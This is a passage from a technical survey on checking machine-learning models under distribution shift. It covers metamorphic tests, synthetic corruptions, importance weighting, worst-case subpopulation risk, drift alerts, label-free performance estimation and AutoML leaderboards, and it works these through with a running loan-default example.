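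Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tried directional and invariance tests on models that predict heart disease. They trained three models on 80% of a public dataset of 303 patients and tested them on the other 61. If x is a patient's file and x′ is a copy with one risk factor raised, the prediction f passes when

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − 0.01

ST depression is a sign on a heart tracing that the heart is under strain. The 0.01 tolerance allows for tiny changes. Swapping the patient's recorded sex was supposed to make no difference, so the two predictions had to be within 0.05 of each other. The table shows how often each model broke each rule.

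| Edit | Logistic regression (AUC 0.87) | Random forest (AUC 0.90) | Neural network (AUC 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age up 5 years | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Blood pressure up 15 mmHg | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol up 30 mg/dl | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression up 1 | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | 87% | 64% | 28% |

The 87% is one fault counted 53 times, because a logistic regression has one coefficient per input. If the coefficient for ST depression is negative, raising ST depression lowers every patient's predicted risk, and only patients whose prediction barely changes pass. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of models for running electricity grids, recommends treating edited copies as repeated measurements of the original case and reporting the worst disagreement among the copies next to the model's accuracy.

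The outcome column may also have been reversed. Wu and colleagues report disease in 54.5% of the patients, but only 139 of the 303 patients (46%) in the original Cleveland records had it. A model trained on reversed outcomes would have just as high an AUC, but its predicted risk would fall as the signs of disease got worse, as happened for most patients with ST depression. If so, the test exposed a serious error that AUC can't detect.

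The sex rule is debatable. Men and women differ in their risk of heart disease, so a model that uses sex isn't necessarily wrong. Wu and colleagues planned to have doctors review their rules but had not yet done so.

They also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure in the training and test data, which changed AUC by at most 0.007. The violation rate fell to zero because a filter for impossible values rejected all 61 edited files for their negative blood pressures, leaving nothing to test. The statement in their abstract that the fault moved the violation rate by 31 to 67 points is therefore misleading. A simple check of each column's range would have found the fault.

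### Artificial damage and real damage

A stress test is useful only if models that perform well under the artificial change also perform well under the real one. The best evidence on whether this holds comes from images, where researchers can photograph real fog as well as simulate it.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's performance under 15 artificial corruptions with its performance on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. They used the middle of five severity levels, because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. Across the models, average performance under the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.759 with performance in the real conditions, and Agnihotri and colleagues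 conclude that researchers no longer need to collect such photographs.

For single conditions, artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), and changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.270). Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did (0.680). A corruption that looks like the real condition to a person may therefore be the wrong test for it. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) had already found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

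Tests can also become too easy. According to *LAION-C* (2025), ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs, no longer presents unfamiliar conditions to models trained on huge collections of web images, because those collections contain similar noise and blur.

### Simulating a different scanner

A validator can try to produce the image that a different scanner would have taken of the same patient, rather than damaging the image in a generic way. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did this for chest X-rays and mammograms in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026). They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one make of scanner, or from patients of one recorded sex, and tested them on X-rays from the other make or sex. They also trained classifiers to sort mammograms from one scanner model into four categories of breast density,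 and tested them on mammograms from three other models.

The simulated images came from a generative model trained on images labelled with the scanner type and, for X-rays, the patient's sex. To convert an image, the model first infers a compact description of it. The researchers then change the scanner label, and the model rebuilds the image from the same description. The anatomy should stay largely the same while the appearance changes to match the new scanner.

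For comparison, they also made standard edits to the original images, changing the gamma, contrast, brightness or sharpness, or blurring them. They measured how much each classifier's performance changed on the simulated images, the edited images and real images from the other group, which they matched by diagnosis and, for X-rays, by age. They used three kinds of neural network, each with three random starting points.

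| Shift | Correlation with real change: simulated images | Correlation with real change: best standard edit | Simulated images gave the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, other scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| X-ray, other sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| X-ray, other scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammogram, other scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The standard edits usually underestimated the harm. They also failed when the X-ray classifiers did better on the new scanner than on the old one, an improvement that the simulated images predicted correctly. Blurring an image seldom makes it easier to classify, so it is a poor test for a shift that might improve performance.

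The high correlations are partly due to the contrast between the two directions of change. For the X-ray scanners, performance fell in one direction and rose in the other. Two well-separated groups of points produce a high correlation even if the order within each group is unclear. Kendall's τ, which considers only the order, was 0.49 for the simulated images and 0.13 for the best standard edit. The simulation was still much better than the edit, but less reliable for choosing between similar classifiers.

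The simulated images did not always give the closest estimate of how much performance really changed. On one mammography scanner, their average error was 0.007, against 0.004 for several of the standard edits, because performance barely changed on that scanner. On another, the simulation was only slightly better than a change in gamma (0.031 against 0.033). The X-ray tests that changed both scanner and sex had as few as 54 cases of pneumonia, and Stammel and colleagues give no significance tests because the classifiers share training methods and test images.

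The main limitation is that the generator was trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses and without the patients in the final test. A hospital could therefore use the method before it has labelled any cases from a new scanner, but not before it has images from one. A lender would have the same problem. Changing "salaried" to "self-employed" in a file is easy, but a real self-employed applicant would also have less regular deposits and a different tax record, and a generator could learn those differences only from data on self-employed applicants.

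### Reweighting the test cases

Changing the mix avoids this problem, because every file in the test is real. Importance weighting gives each test case a weight equal to how common its inputs will be, divided by how common they were:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The estimated error in the new mix is the average of each case's loss multiplied by its weight:

new error ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · lossᵢ

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) credits the method to Shimodaira (2000). The method is valid under covariate shift, where P(Y|X) stays the same.

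Suppose that the lender has 1,000 test loans. Of these, 800 are to salaried borrowers, with 40 errors, and 200 are to self-employed borrowers, with 50 errors. The lender wants to know the error rate if the two groups become equal in number. The weight of a salaried loan is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the weight of a self-employed loan is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted number of errors is

40 × 0.625 + 50 × 2.5 = 25 + 125 = 150

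which is 15% of 1,000, as the first section found by combining the group error rates.

With one column, weighting is a longer way of doing that sum, but it becomes useful when many inputs change at once and the validator can't list every group. A common way to find the weights is to mix old files with files from the new population and train a classifier to tell them apart. A pool of 1,000 old and 1,000 new files would contain 800 old and 500 new salaried applicants. The odds that a salaried file is new are 500 to 800, or 0.625, which is its weight. If the pool has unequal numbers of old and new files, the validator multiplies the odds by the number of old files divided by the number of new ones.

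### When a few cases carry the estimate

Weighting makes the estimate less certain, because it relies more heavily on fewer cases. The usual check is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The lender's effective sample size is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 weighted loans are roughly as informative as 640 unweighted ones. The 15% estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the original 9%.

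The problem gets much worse when the new mix contains many people who were rare in the old one. Suppose only five of the 1,000 test loans went to delivery couriers, but the lender expects couriers to make up 30% of applicants. Each courier's loan then has a weight of 60, and the effective sample size falls to 54. If the model happened to be right about all five, the lender would conclude that couriers are safe to score. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the general point that weights can match the new population well on average and still give unstable results because a few rare cases have very large weights.

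Milder shifts are easier to handle. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reweighted a sample of American census records to match a population with a different mix of ages. The median weight was 0.82 and the largest was 4.7. The effective sample size was still 74.5% of the original.

A validator can also soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the lender's weights become about 0.79 and 1.58, and the effective sample size rises to 900. But the weighted sample is only one-third self-employed, so the estimated error is 11.7% instead of the correct 15%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* notes that the best power depends on things the analyst doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how accurate the weights are.

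Weighting cannot help, whatever the power, if the old sample contains no couriers, because there are no cases to weight. The calculation then describes only the other applicants, with no sign that a group is missing. The validator therefore has to compare the list of expected applicants with the test data first. A lender that has always rejected applicants below a certain income has this problem with all of them.

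### The worst-off share of cases

Importance weighting requires the validator to specify the new mix. Worst-case subpopulation risk is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data, so the validator has to choose only its minimum size, α. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define it by splitting the population P into a subpopulation Q and the rest:

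P = a·Q + (1 − a)·Q′, with a ≥ α

The worst-case risk is the largest average loss under any such Q. The validator also chooses the characteristics that define subpopulations, such as age, region or type of employment.

To calculate it, the validator sorts people by their expected loss and averages over the worst α of them. For the lender's model, let α be 30% and assume that the error rate is the same for everyone within each employment type. The worst 30% of applicants are then all of the self-employed, who make up 20%, and another 10% who are salaried:

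(0.20 × 25% + 0.10 × 5%) / 0.30 ≈ 18.3%

An equivalent formula subtracts a threshold η from each person's expected loss, sets negative remainders to zero, averages over everyone, divides by α and adds η back. With η = 5%, only the self-employed have a positive remainder, of 20 points, so the result is 5% + (0.2 × 20%)/0.3, or 18.3% again.

The lender's other candidate errs on 8% of salaried and 13% of self-employed applicants. Its overall error is also 9%, but its worst-case risk is only 11.3%. This difference between models with equal scores is the underspecification described earlier.

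The same calculation can start from an acceptable error rate and find the smallest safe α. For any α from 20% to 100%, the first model's worst-case risk is 5% + 4%/α. If the lender can accept an error rate of up to 15%, the smallest safe α is 40%. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness. It means that no subpopulation of at least 40% of applicants, defined by employment type, has an error rate above 15%. The worst subpopulation of that size is half salaried and half self-employed, the same mix as in the importance-weighting example.

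The assumption about uniform error matters because picking the worst 30% of individual loans would give a meaningless answer. The model is wrong on only 9% of loans, so all its mistakes would fall within that 30%, and the error rate there would be 30%. Li and colleagues avoid this by using expected loss. They train a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from the chosen characteristics, take the share of the remaining data with the highest predicted loss, and then correct for the second model's errors.

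The choice of characteristics determines how strict the test is. For a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so a test that considered only age would have missed this variation. Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the proportion of cases in a group that matters. They used 5% for the warfarin data because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of patients.

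Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure a model's stability by finding the smallest change to the data that makes its loss reach a chosen level. The change can alter the cases, reweight them, or do both. A model that needs a larger change to reach that loss is more stable.

### Moving the records instead of reweighting them

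Reweighting can't create an applicant unlike those already in the data. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, therefore move the records. They choose a new average for one or more columns and look for the dataset closest to the original that has it. Closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the records have to move to turn one dataset into the other. In symbols, they minimise

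W₂²(P, Q) subject to E_P[Φ(X)] = t

where Q is the original data, P is the altered data, Φ picks out the columns and t is their new average.

Suppose the lender wants to lower the average income from 40,000 to 36,000. Taking 4,000 from everyone gives an average squared change of 4,000², or 16 million. Taking 8,000 from half of them gives the same average income but an average squared change of 32 million. Monteiro and Loubes prove that shifting every value by the same amount always gives the smallest average squared change when the constraint is on the average of a column.

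Keeping the new data as close as possible to the old is meant to keep the shift plausible, and it preserves the spread of incomes and their correlations with other columns. But individual records can still become impossible. An applicant with an income of 3,000 now has −1,000, and any debt-to-income ratio in the record no longer matches the income. At the strongest setting, the column's average moves to its 5th or 95th percentile, which would be an extraordinary change in a real population.

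Monteiro and Loubes trained four kinds of model on 48,842 American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then altered one column at a time at 21 levels. The share of people predicted to be high earners rose with education, and with average age until about 50. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, depended most on capital gains. Changing age or education altered nearly 10% of predictions. In a separate test on photographs of clothing, brightening the images changed nearly 20% of predictions, while darkening them had little effect.

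Such tests do not prove that a model is fair, because a favourable choice of test population can hide a disparity. In one test, raising everyone's capital gains narrowed the gap between the rates at which a model predicted high incomes for women and for men, though the model had not changed.

These figures measure the models' sensitivity rather than their accuracy, because the moved records have no true outcomes. A changed prediction may well be correct, since a model should predict more high incomes if people have more education. The paper's introduction also describes a search for the most harmful shift within a set distance, but its experiments fix the average and find the nearest dataset with that average, so they don't show how badly the models could do.

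### Changes in how people behave

None of these methods can show how applicants will behave after a concept shift. In the first section's example, the error rate on salaried applicants doubled and raised the overall error to 13%. Reweighting the old data based only on applicants' inputs can't reproduce this, because the salaried borrowers in the reweighted data still repay as often as they used to.

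Corrupting the inputs can change P(Y|X), as the failed join did, but only by making the records less accurate.

A validator can give extra weight to salaried loans that defaulted, so that a larger share of people with the same files fail to repay. If the model's mistakes on salaried applicants are all unexpected defaults, raising those loans from 5% to 10% of the salaried group gives the overall 13%. But the validator is then guessing how much more often people will default, and the test shows only what would happen if the guess were right.

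## Checking a deployed model before the true outcomes are known

The lender learns only after 12 months whether a loan counts as defaulted, so it can't fully judge the model's predictions on January's loans until the following January. Banks often learn of a card fraud sooner, days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. In the music-streaming data that Leest and colleagues studied, the company learns 37 days after the prediction whether a subscriber has left. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this delay the blind period.

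The lender has the new applicants' files and the model's predictions from the first day. It can compare them with earlier files and predictions, or use them to estimate how often the model is wrong.

### Comparing new files with old ones

A two-sample test measures how unlikely the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single numerical column, such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions, the same statistic as in Wang's credit checks. If 40% of old applicants and 45% of new ones earn less than 30,000, and the gap is no wider at any other income, the statistic is 0.05.

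Whether the gap counts as a shift depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 files in each set, the gap has to exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 files in each, a gap of about 0.006 is enough, so a lender with a lot of data will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead. The lender divides a column into bins and adds up, over all the bins,

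PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If salaried applicants fall from 80% to 50% and self-employed ones rise from 20% to 50%, the PSI is 0.14 + 0.27, or about 0.42. Financial firms commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov points out that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. The threshold is also unreliable for small samples. With ten bins and only 50 new files, the PSI averages nearly 0.2 even if nothing has changed.

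Both methods examine one column at a time, so they miss changes in the relationships between columns. Incomes and debts could each keep the same distribution while the largest debts moved from high earners to low earners. A classifier trained to tell old files from new ones, like the one that supplied the weights in the reweighting test, can detect this. If it does better than chance on files held out from its training, the distribution has changed.

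In 2022, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, in *Auto ML Two-Sample Test*, used an AutoML tool as the detector. Their test works as follows:

1. Split the old files and the new files in half.
2. In one half, label old files 0 and new files 1, and let the open-source tool AutoGluon build the best predictor of that label within a time limit.
3. Use the predictor to score the other half, and subtract the average score of the old files from that of the new files.
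4. Shuffle the scores between the two groups many times, and recalculate the difference each time.

If T of B shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if 9 of 999 shuffles do, the p-value is 1%. Shuffling takes little compute because it reuses the scores and needs no retraining.

Kübler and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the test has the most power to detect a difference when it uses the predictor with the lowest squared error. AutoML tools search for models that are accurate on held-out data, which is what the user needs here. The test was competitive with specialised methods on a benchmark of shifted images, without any manual adjustment. The user can also look at the files with the highest scores to see what is new. Kübler and colleagues recommend a simpler test, such as a t-test, when the user already knows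 what kind of change to expect.

### Harmless alarms and unnoticed losses

The earlier lender examples show how poorly a drift measure can track the damage to a model. The table gives the PSI of the column that changed most.

| What happened | PSI | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed applicants rose from 20% to 50% | 0.42 | Error rose from 9% to 15% |
| A new branch brought in more debt-free applicants | 0.27 | None, since the predicted risks were still right |
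| A failed join recorded many people's debts as zero | 0.27 | The model underestimated defaults by a quarter |
| Salaried applicants with the same files defaulted more often | 0 | Error rose from 9% to 13% |

The new branch and the failed join have the same PSI because they produce the same recorded data. In the last row, the inputs haven't changed, so no test of the inputs can detect the problem, however much data the lender has.

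In an experiment with about 590,000 card transactions, Solozobov added several kinds of drift and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days in which the true outcomes were unknown. A combination of drift measures detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the link between the inputs and fraud changed. The result follows from how the experiment was built, but the situation is realistic. Fraudsters try to make their transactions look ordinary, so a new type of fraud may barely change the inputs.

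Many teams also monitor the model's predictions. This filters out changes in columns that the model hardly uses, since those barely affect its predictions. It does not reveal a pure concept shift, because a fixed model that receives the same inputs will make the same predictions.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that teams may pay for unnecessary retraining if they treat every shift in the data as a loss of performance.

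### What practitioners say about alerts

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022 for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. Many had set alerts on every input and prediction, and the alerts often fired while the model was performing adequately. One engineer ignored most of them, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. Some teams silenced their alerts, which risks missing a real decline.

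Another engineer said that measuring the data was easy but nobody knew where to set the thresholds. One company built a second model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Six groups tracked the model's predictions as their main general warning sign. Six also named faults in the data as a problem, the most common kind of failure. Most groups said they could easily see a shift but struggled to tell whether it came from a fault or a harmless change. To find out, some asked business analysts whether a sales campaign or a supply problem could explain it.

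One team reduced its false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a column and the distribution of predictions. Comparing groups of customers can also help. In one incident, the predictions shifted for every group but in different ways, which suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the model. Such checks don't catch everything, and another team took a few months to notice that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data.

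Both studies rely on accounts from small groups of people, and neither examined alert logs or measured how often an alert preceded a real loss. The 90% figure is one engineer's impression. But both studies report that alerts on the data are a poor guide to which problems matter.

### Limiting false alarms

Some false alarms come from testing too often. A lender that tests 40 columns every week at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms a week, or 104 a year, even if nothing changes. The lender had the same problem earlier when it tested many slices at once, but here the number of tests grows for as long as the model is in use.

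*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared ways of testing a model repeatedly. When accuracy was constant, repeated tests without a correction raised alarms far more often than the intended 5%. Schemes based on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) stayed close to 5%. A CUSUM adds up the deviations from a reference level, so random ones mostly cancel out while a small, steady decline accumulates. Other corrected tests worked better when the user wanted an alarm only for declines above a chosen size.

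A confidence sequence is another solution. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, with lower limits Lₜ and upper limits Uₜ, that contain the true values Eₜ at all times at once with high probability. In the notation of *Alignment Monitoring* (2025),

P(Lₜ ≤ Eₜ ≤ Uₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 5%, the lender could check its model every day for years and raise an alarm only when the whole interval lies above an acceptable error rate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm would be at most 5%. But the intervals are wider, so the lender would notice a real decline later.

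These methods control only the alarms that arise by chance. If the lender monitors its input columns, the new branch will still set off an alarm, because the applicants really have changed.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

What the lender wants to know is the error rate, and some methods try to estimate it directly. The simplest uses the model's own confidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to its prediction. If the model predicts that an applicant will repay and gives a 5% risk of default, its confidence is 95%. The estimated accuracy is the average confidence over the new cases:

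estimated accuracy = (1/n) · Σ confidenceᵢ

Suppose the lender's model is 95% confident about every salaried applicant and 75% confident about every self-employed one, which matches its past error rates of 5% and 25%. With the old mix of applicants, its average confidence is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%, so the estimated error is 9%. When the two groups become equal in number, the average falls to 85%, and the lender correctly estimates an error of 15% before any outcomes are known.

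Kivimäki and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on the new data. They worked out its margin of error by treating each prediction as a coin toss with its own chance of being correct. For 200 applicants at the old mix, the lender should expect an accuracy of 91%, give or take about 4 points.

When salaried applicants start to default more often, however, the model stays 95% confident about them, so the estimated error remains at 9% while the true error is 13%. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate performance after a shift. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, attribute unreliable estimates to deep networks'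 overconfidence, which is often worse when one class is rare. They recalibrate each class separately, which would suit lending, where defaulters are the minority.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a model's error rate on new cases with a confidence threshold instead of an average. They set the threshold so that the share of old, labelled cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of new cases below the threshold is the estimated error rate. For example, if the model was wrong on 90 of 1,000 old loans, the lender finds the confidence level that 90 of those loans fall below, say 72%. If 130 of the next 1,000 applicants fall below 72%, the estimated error rate is 13%.

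On image and text benchmarks, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Kivimäki and colleagues later found that simply averaging the model's confidence often did better than more complex methods on simulated data, though the best method varied greatly from case to case. The error of these estimates often rose with the model's calibration error. Kivimäki and colleagues also note that most earlier tests used thousands of cases at a time, while a team monitoring a model may have only a few hundred.

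### Correcting the confidence for a new mix

A change in the mix of applicants can make a model miscalibrated even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose that half of the applicants to whom the model gives a 20% risk are salaried people whose real risk is 10%, and the other half are self-employed people whose real risk is 30%. The model is well calibrated at that score, but if the self-employed share rises to three quarters, the real risk among these applicants becomes 25%.

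Importance weighting can correct this. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) get the weights from a classifier that separates old files from new ones, as the lender did in its reweighting test. They then use the weighted old loans to learn a new conversion from the model's scores to probabilities, which would turn a score of 20% into a probability of 25%. Applying it to the new applicants gives each one a corrected probability of default, cᵢ. The estimated accuracy is the average, over all new applicants, of cᵢ for those the model predicts will default and 1 − cᵢ for the others.

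For accuracy and similar measures, the estimate can't be off by more than the calibration error that remains after the correction. The method can also estimate measures such as F1, but this guarantee doesn't cover them.

The team tested the method on American census data for five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. Excluding cases with too little data or a model worse than chance left 959 combinations of dataset and model. They report that their method estimated accuracy, AUC and F1 more accurately than the others did. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, which makes software for this kind of monitoring. Census data from the same state probably change little in two years, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method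 handles sudden shifts.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Like any importance weighting, the corrected estimate requires that the change be a covariate shift and that the old data include every type of new applicant. Plain average confidence requires the model to be calibrated on the new data, which the lender can't check without outcomes.

Better statistical methods can't remove the need for an assumption. Suppose that 10% of the lender's past applicants defaulted, and that 60% of the defaulters had recently missed a payment when they applied, compared with 20% of the others. Then 24% of all applicants had recently missed a payment, and 25% of them defaulted, compared with 5.3% of the rest. The model predicts that everyone will repay, because nobody's risk is above 50%, so its error rate equals the default rate.

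Now 28% of new applicants have a recent missed payment. If this is covariate shift, each type of applicant defaults as often as before, and the error rate is

0.28 × 25% + 0.72 × 5.3% ≈ 10.8%

If the change is label shift, defaulters and repayers each look the same as before, so the extra missed payments must come from a higher default rate. That rate, d, satisfies 0.6d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.28, so d is 20%. The same files and past data are therefore consistent with an error rate of either 10.8% or 20%.

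Garg and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new inputs determine the accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) for that data. Any method that is right under covariate shift will therefore be wrong in some cases of label shift, and vice versa. To choose between the two assumptions, the lender needs outside information, such as the news that a rival has closed and its worst customers have moved.

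### When the people and the pipeline both change

Leest and colleagues made the same point in October 2026 about changes in people and faults in the data pipeline. Their example uses public data from the music-streaming service KKBOX and a LightGBM model that predicts which subscribers won't renew. They created three situations. In the first, they sampled low-activity subscribers more often to simulate a rise in their share. In the second, a failed join set the recorded activity of a random half of subscribers to zero. The third combined the two.

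They then compared three methods of estimating the model's F1 score in each situation without the new outcomes. The first assumed that F1 hadn't changed, and the second was importance weighting. The third, optimal transport, matches each new record to an old one so that the records move as little as possible overall, and assumes that the outcome stays with the record. This assumption is reasonable if the pipeline has altered people's records but their behavior hasn't changed. The table shows each method's average error over 30 repetitions, on F1's scale from 0 to 1.

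| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when behaviour had changed. After the failed join, it treated active people with a recorded activity of zero as inactive, and so overestimated how many of them would leave. Optimal transport had the opposite weakness, because it assumed that people who really had become less active would leave no more often than before. With both changes at once, each method was less accurate than assuming no change.

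Leest and colleagues' own method uses records that data pipelines often already keep, such as whether each join succeeded or when a table was last updated. It reproduces the present conditions on old cases with known outcomes:

1. Find out from the pipeline's records which faults are present and how common they are.
2. Apply the same faults at the same rate to the old cases.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only columns or rows that the faults haven't affected.
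4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against their known outcomes.
5. Undo one fault, score the model again, and take the difference as the benefit of repairing that fault.

The lender could have used this on its failed join. If it had set half of the applicants' debts to zero in its old test loans, the model would have predicted an average risk of 7.5%, although 10% of those loans had defaulted. The lender would have found the problem months before the new loans came due.

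To test the method, the team added six kinds of fault to data from the 12 public TableShift tasks, KKBOX, taxi trips and LendingClub loans. The faults included missing values, failed joins, out-of-date tables and changed category codes. The team used linear models, LightGBM and neural networks. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in hundredths, for faults that caused missing data.

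| Data and measure | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, F1 | 4.81 | 3.99 | 12.22 | 2.63 |
| Subscribers leaving, F1 | 11.21 | 9.87 | 15.71 | 6.84 |
| Loan default, F1 | 2.90 | 3.45 | 4.22 | 3.39 |
| Loan default, accuracy | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| Loan default, AUC | 2.80 | 2.12 | 2.76 | 1.15 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for F1 on the loan data, assuming no change gave the smallest error. For every dataset, measure and type of fault reported, the combined method estimated the benefit of repairs more accurately when it reweighted the old cases to match the new population. When four faults occurred together, it was more accurate than importance weighting after the team had identified just one of them.

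The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring on the KKBOX data with five overlapping faults. In week 6, a join was failing for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in the payment codes would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date activity table would have lowered F1. A team that repaired faults in order of size could spend time on the wrong ones.

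The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even in the data without added faults, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The cause is unknown, but reweighting can't reproduce a change in how people with the same data behave.

The main experiments also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew which faults they had added and never tested what happens when a team identifies the wrong one. They assigned missing values and failed joins at random, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that missing values in census tables nearly always follow a pattern. The results support separating pipeline faults from changes in the population, but the method still needs to be tested on a running system with real faults.

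### Getting some outcomes sooner

Only outcomes can reveal a pure concept shift, and sometimes an organisation can get a few of them early. One company in Shankar and colleagues' interviews hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day by hand, or about 600 a month. If the model's true error rate is 9%, the rate measured on 600 cases will usually fall between 6.7% and 11.3%, so a rise to 13% would normally be visible within a month.

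Some teams in the 2025 focus groups kept running the model silently on a small share of cases, without acting on its predictions. Other teams couldn't do this because of regulation or the consequences of leaving a case untreated.

Nobody can label a new loan by hand, because the borrower hasn't yet repaid or defaulted. But the lender can see early missed payments within weeks and compare them with those on older loans at the same age. This also assumes that early missed payments still lead to default as often as they used to.

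## What AutoML systems optimise and what they leave unchecked

Every test described so far starts with someone's idea of how the data might change. The lender suspects that more freelancers will apply, or that a join will fail, and measures how that would affect the model. An AutoML tool compares many models without this input, so the model it returns depends on how it scores them.

### From a table to a model

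Suppose the lender gives an AutoML tool its file of old loans. According to *H2O AutoML*, the guide to an open-source tool from the company H2O.ai, the user then only has to name the column to predict. If the user sets neither a time limit nor a maximum number of models, the search runs for an hour.

According to its reference page, *TabularPredictor.fit*, AutoGluon, the tool that Kübler and colleagues used to detect shifts, first prepares the columns, which includes converting dates into a count of milliseconds. If the lender leaves the application date in its table, every future applicant will have a higher number than anyone in the training data. Loans chosen at random for model selection can't reveal this problem, because their dates fall among those of the training loans.

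The tool then searches for a good combination of algorithm and settings. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (Celik and Vanschoren, 2020) describes the three main search strategies. Random search tries settings at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a second model to the scores so far to guess which untried settings are worth testing. Genetic programming combines and mutates the best pipelines found so far. Any of these can start with small samples of the data and use the full table only for the most promising candidates.

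Some tools do much of the search before the user runs them. AutoGluon, for example, doesn't tune settings by default. Its "best quality" option trains about 100 models that its developers picked in advance, based on results from 200 other datasets. The "extreme quality" option in version 1.6 uses only seven, led by tabular foundation models.

Tools also stop tuning weak candidates early. MLJAR's *Which mode should I choose?*, a guide to another open-source tool, describes the rule for its most thorough mode. After three successful trials, an algorithm gets no further tuning unless its best result achieves at least 80% of the leader's improvement over the first model. If the first model erred on 12% of the lender's loans and the leader on 9%, the cutoff is 9.6%. An algorithm that erred on 9.7% of the old loans would get no more trials, even if it would have held up better in a changed market.

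Most tools finish by combining candidates into an ensemble, and they choose its members by the same kind of score. MLJAR, for example, adds a model only if it reduces the ensemble's validation error by at least 1%.

The user receives a ranked list of models, usually called a leaderboard, and a model ready to make predictions. In one example in H2O's guide, the leaderboard ranks 22 models by AUC and lists four measures of error. All five columns come from the same cross-validation. The top two models differ by 0.0013 in AUC, and no column shows how the models would perform on different data.

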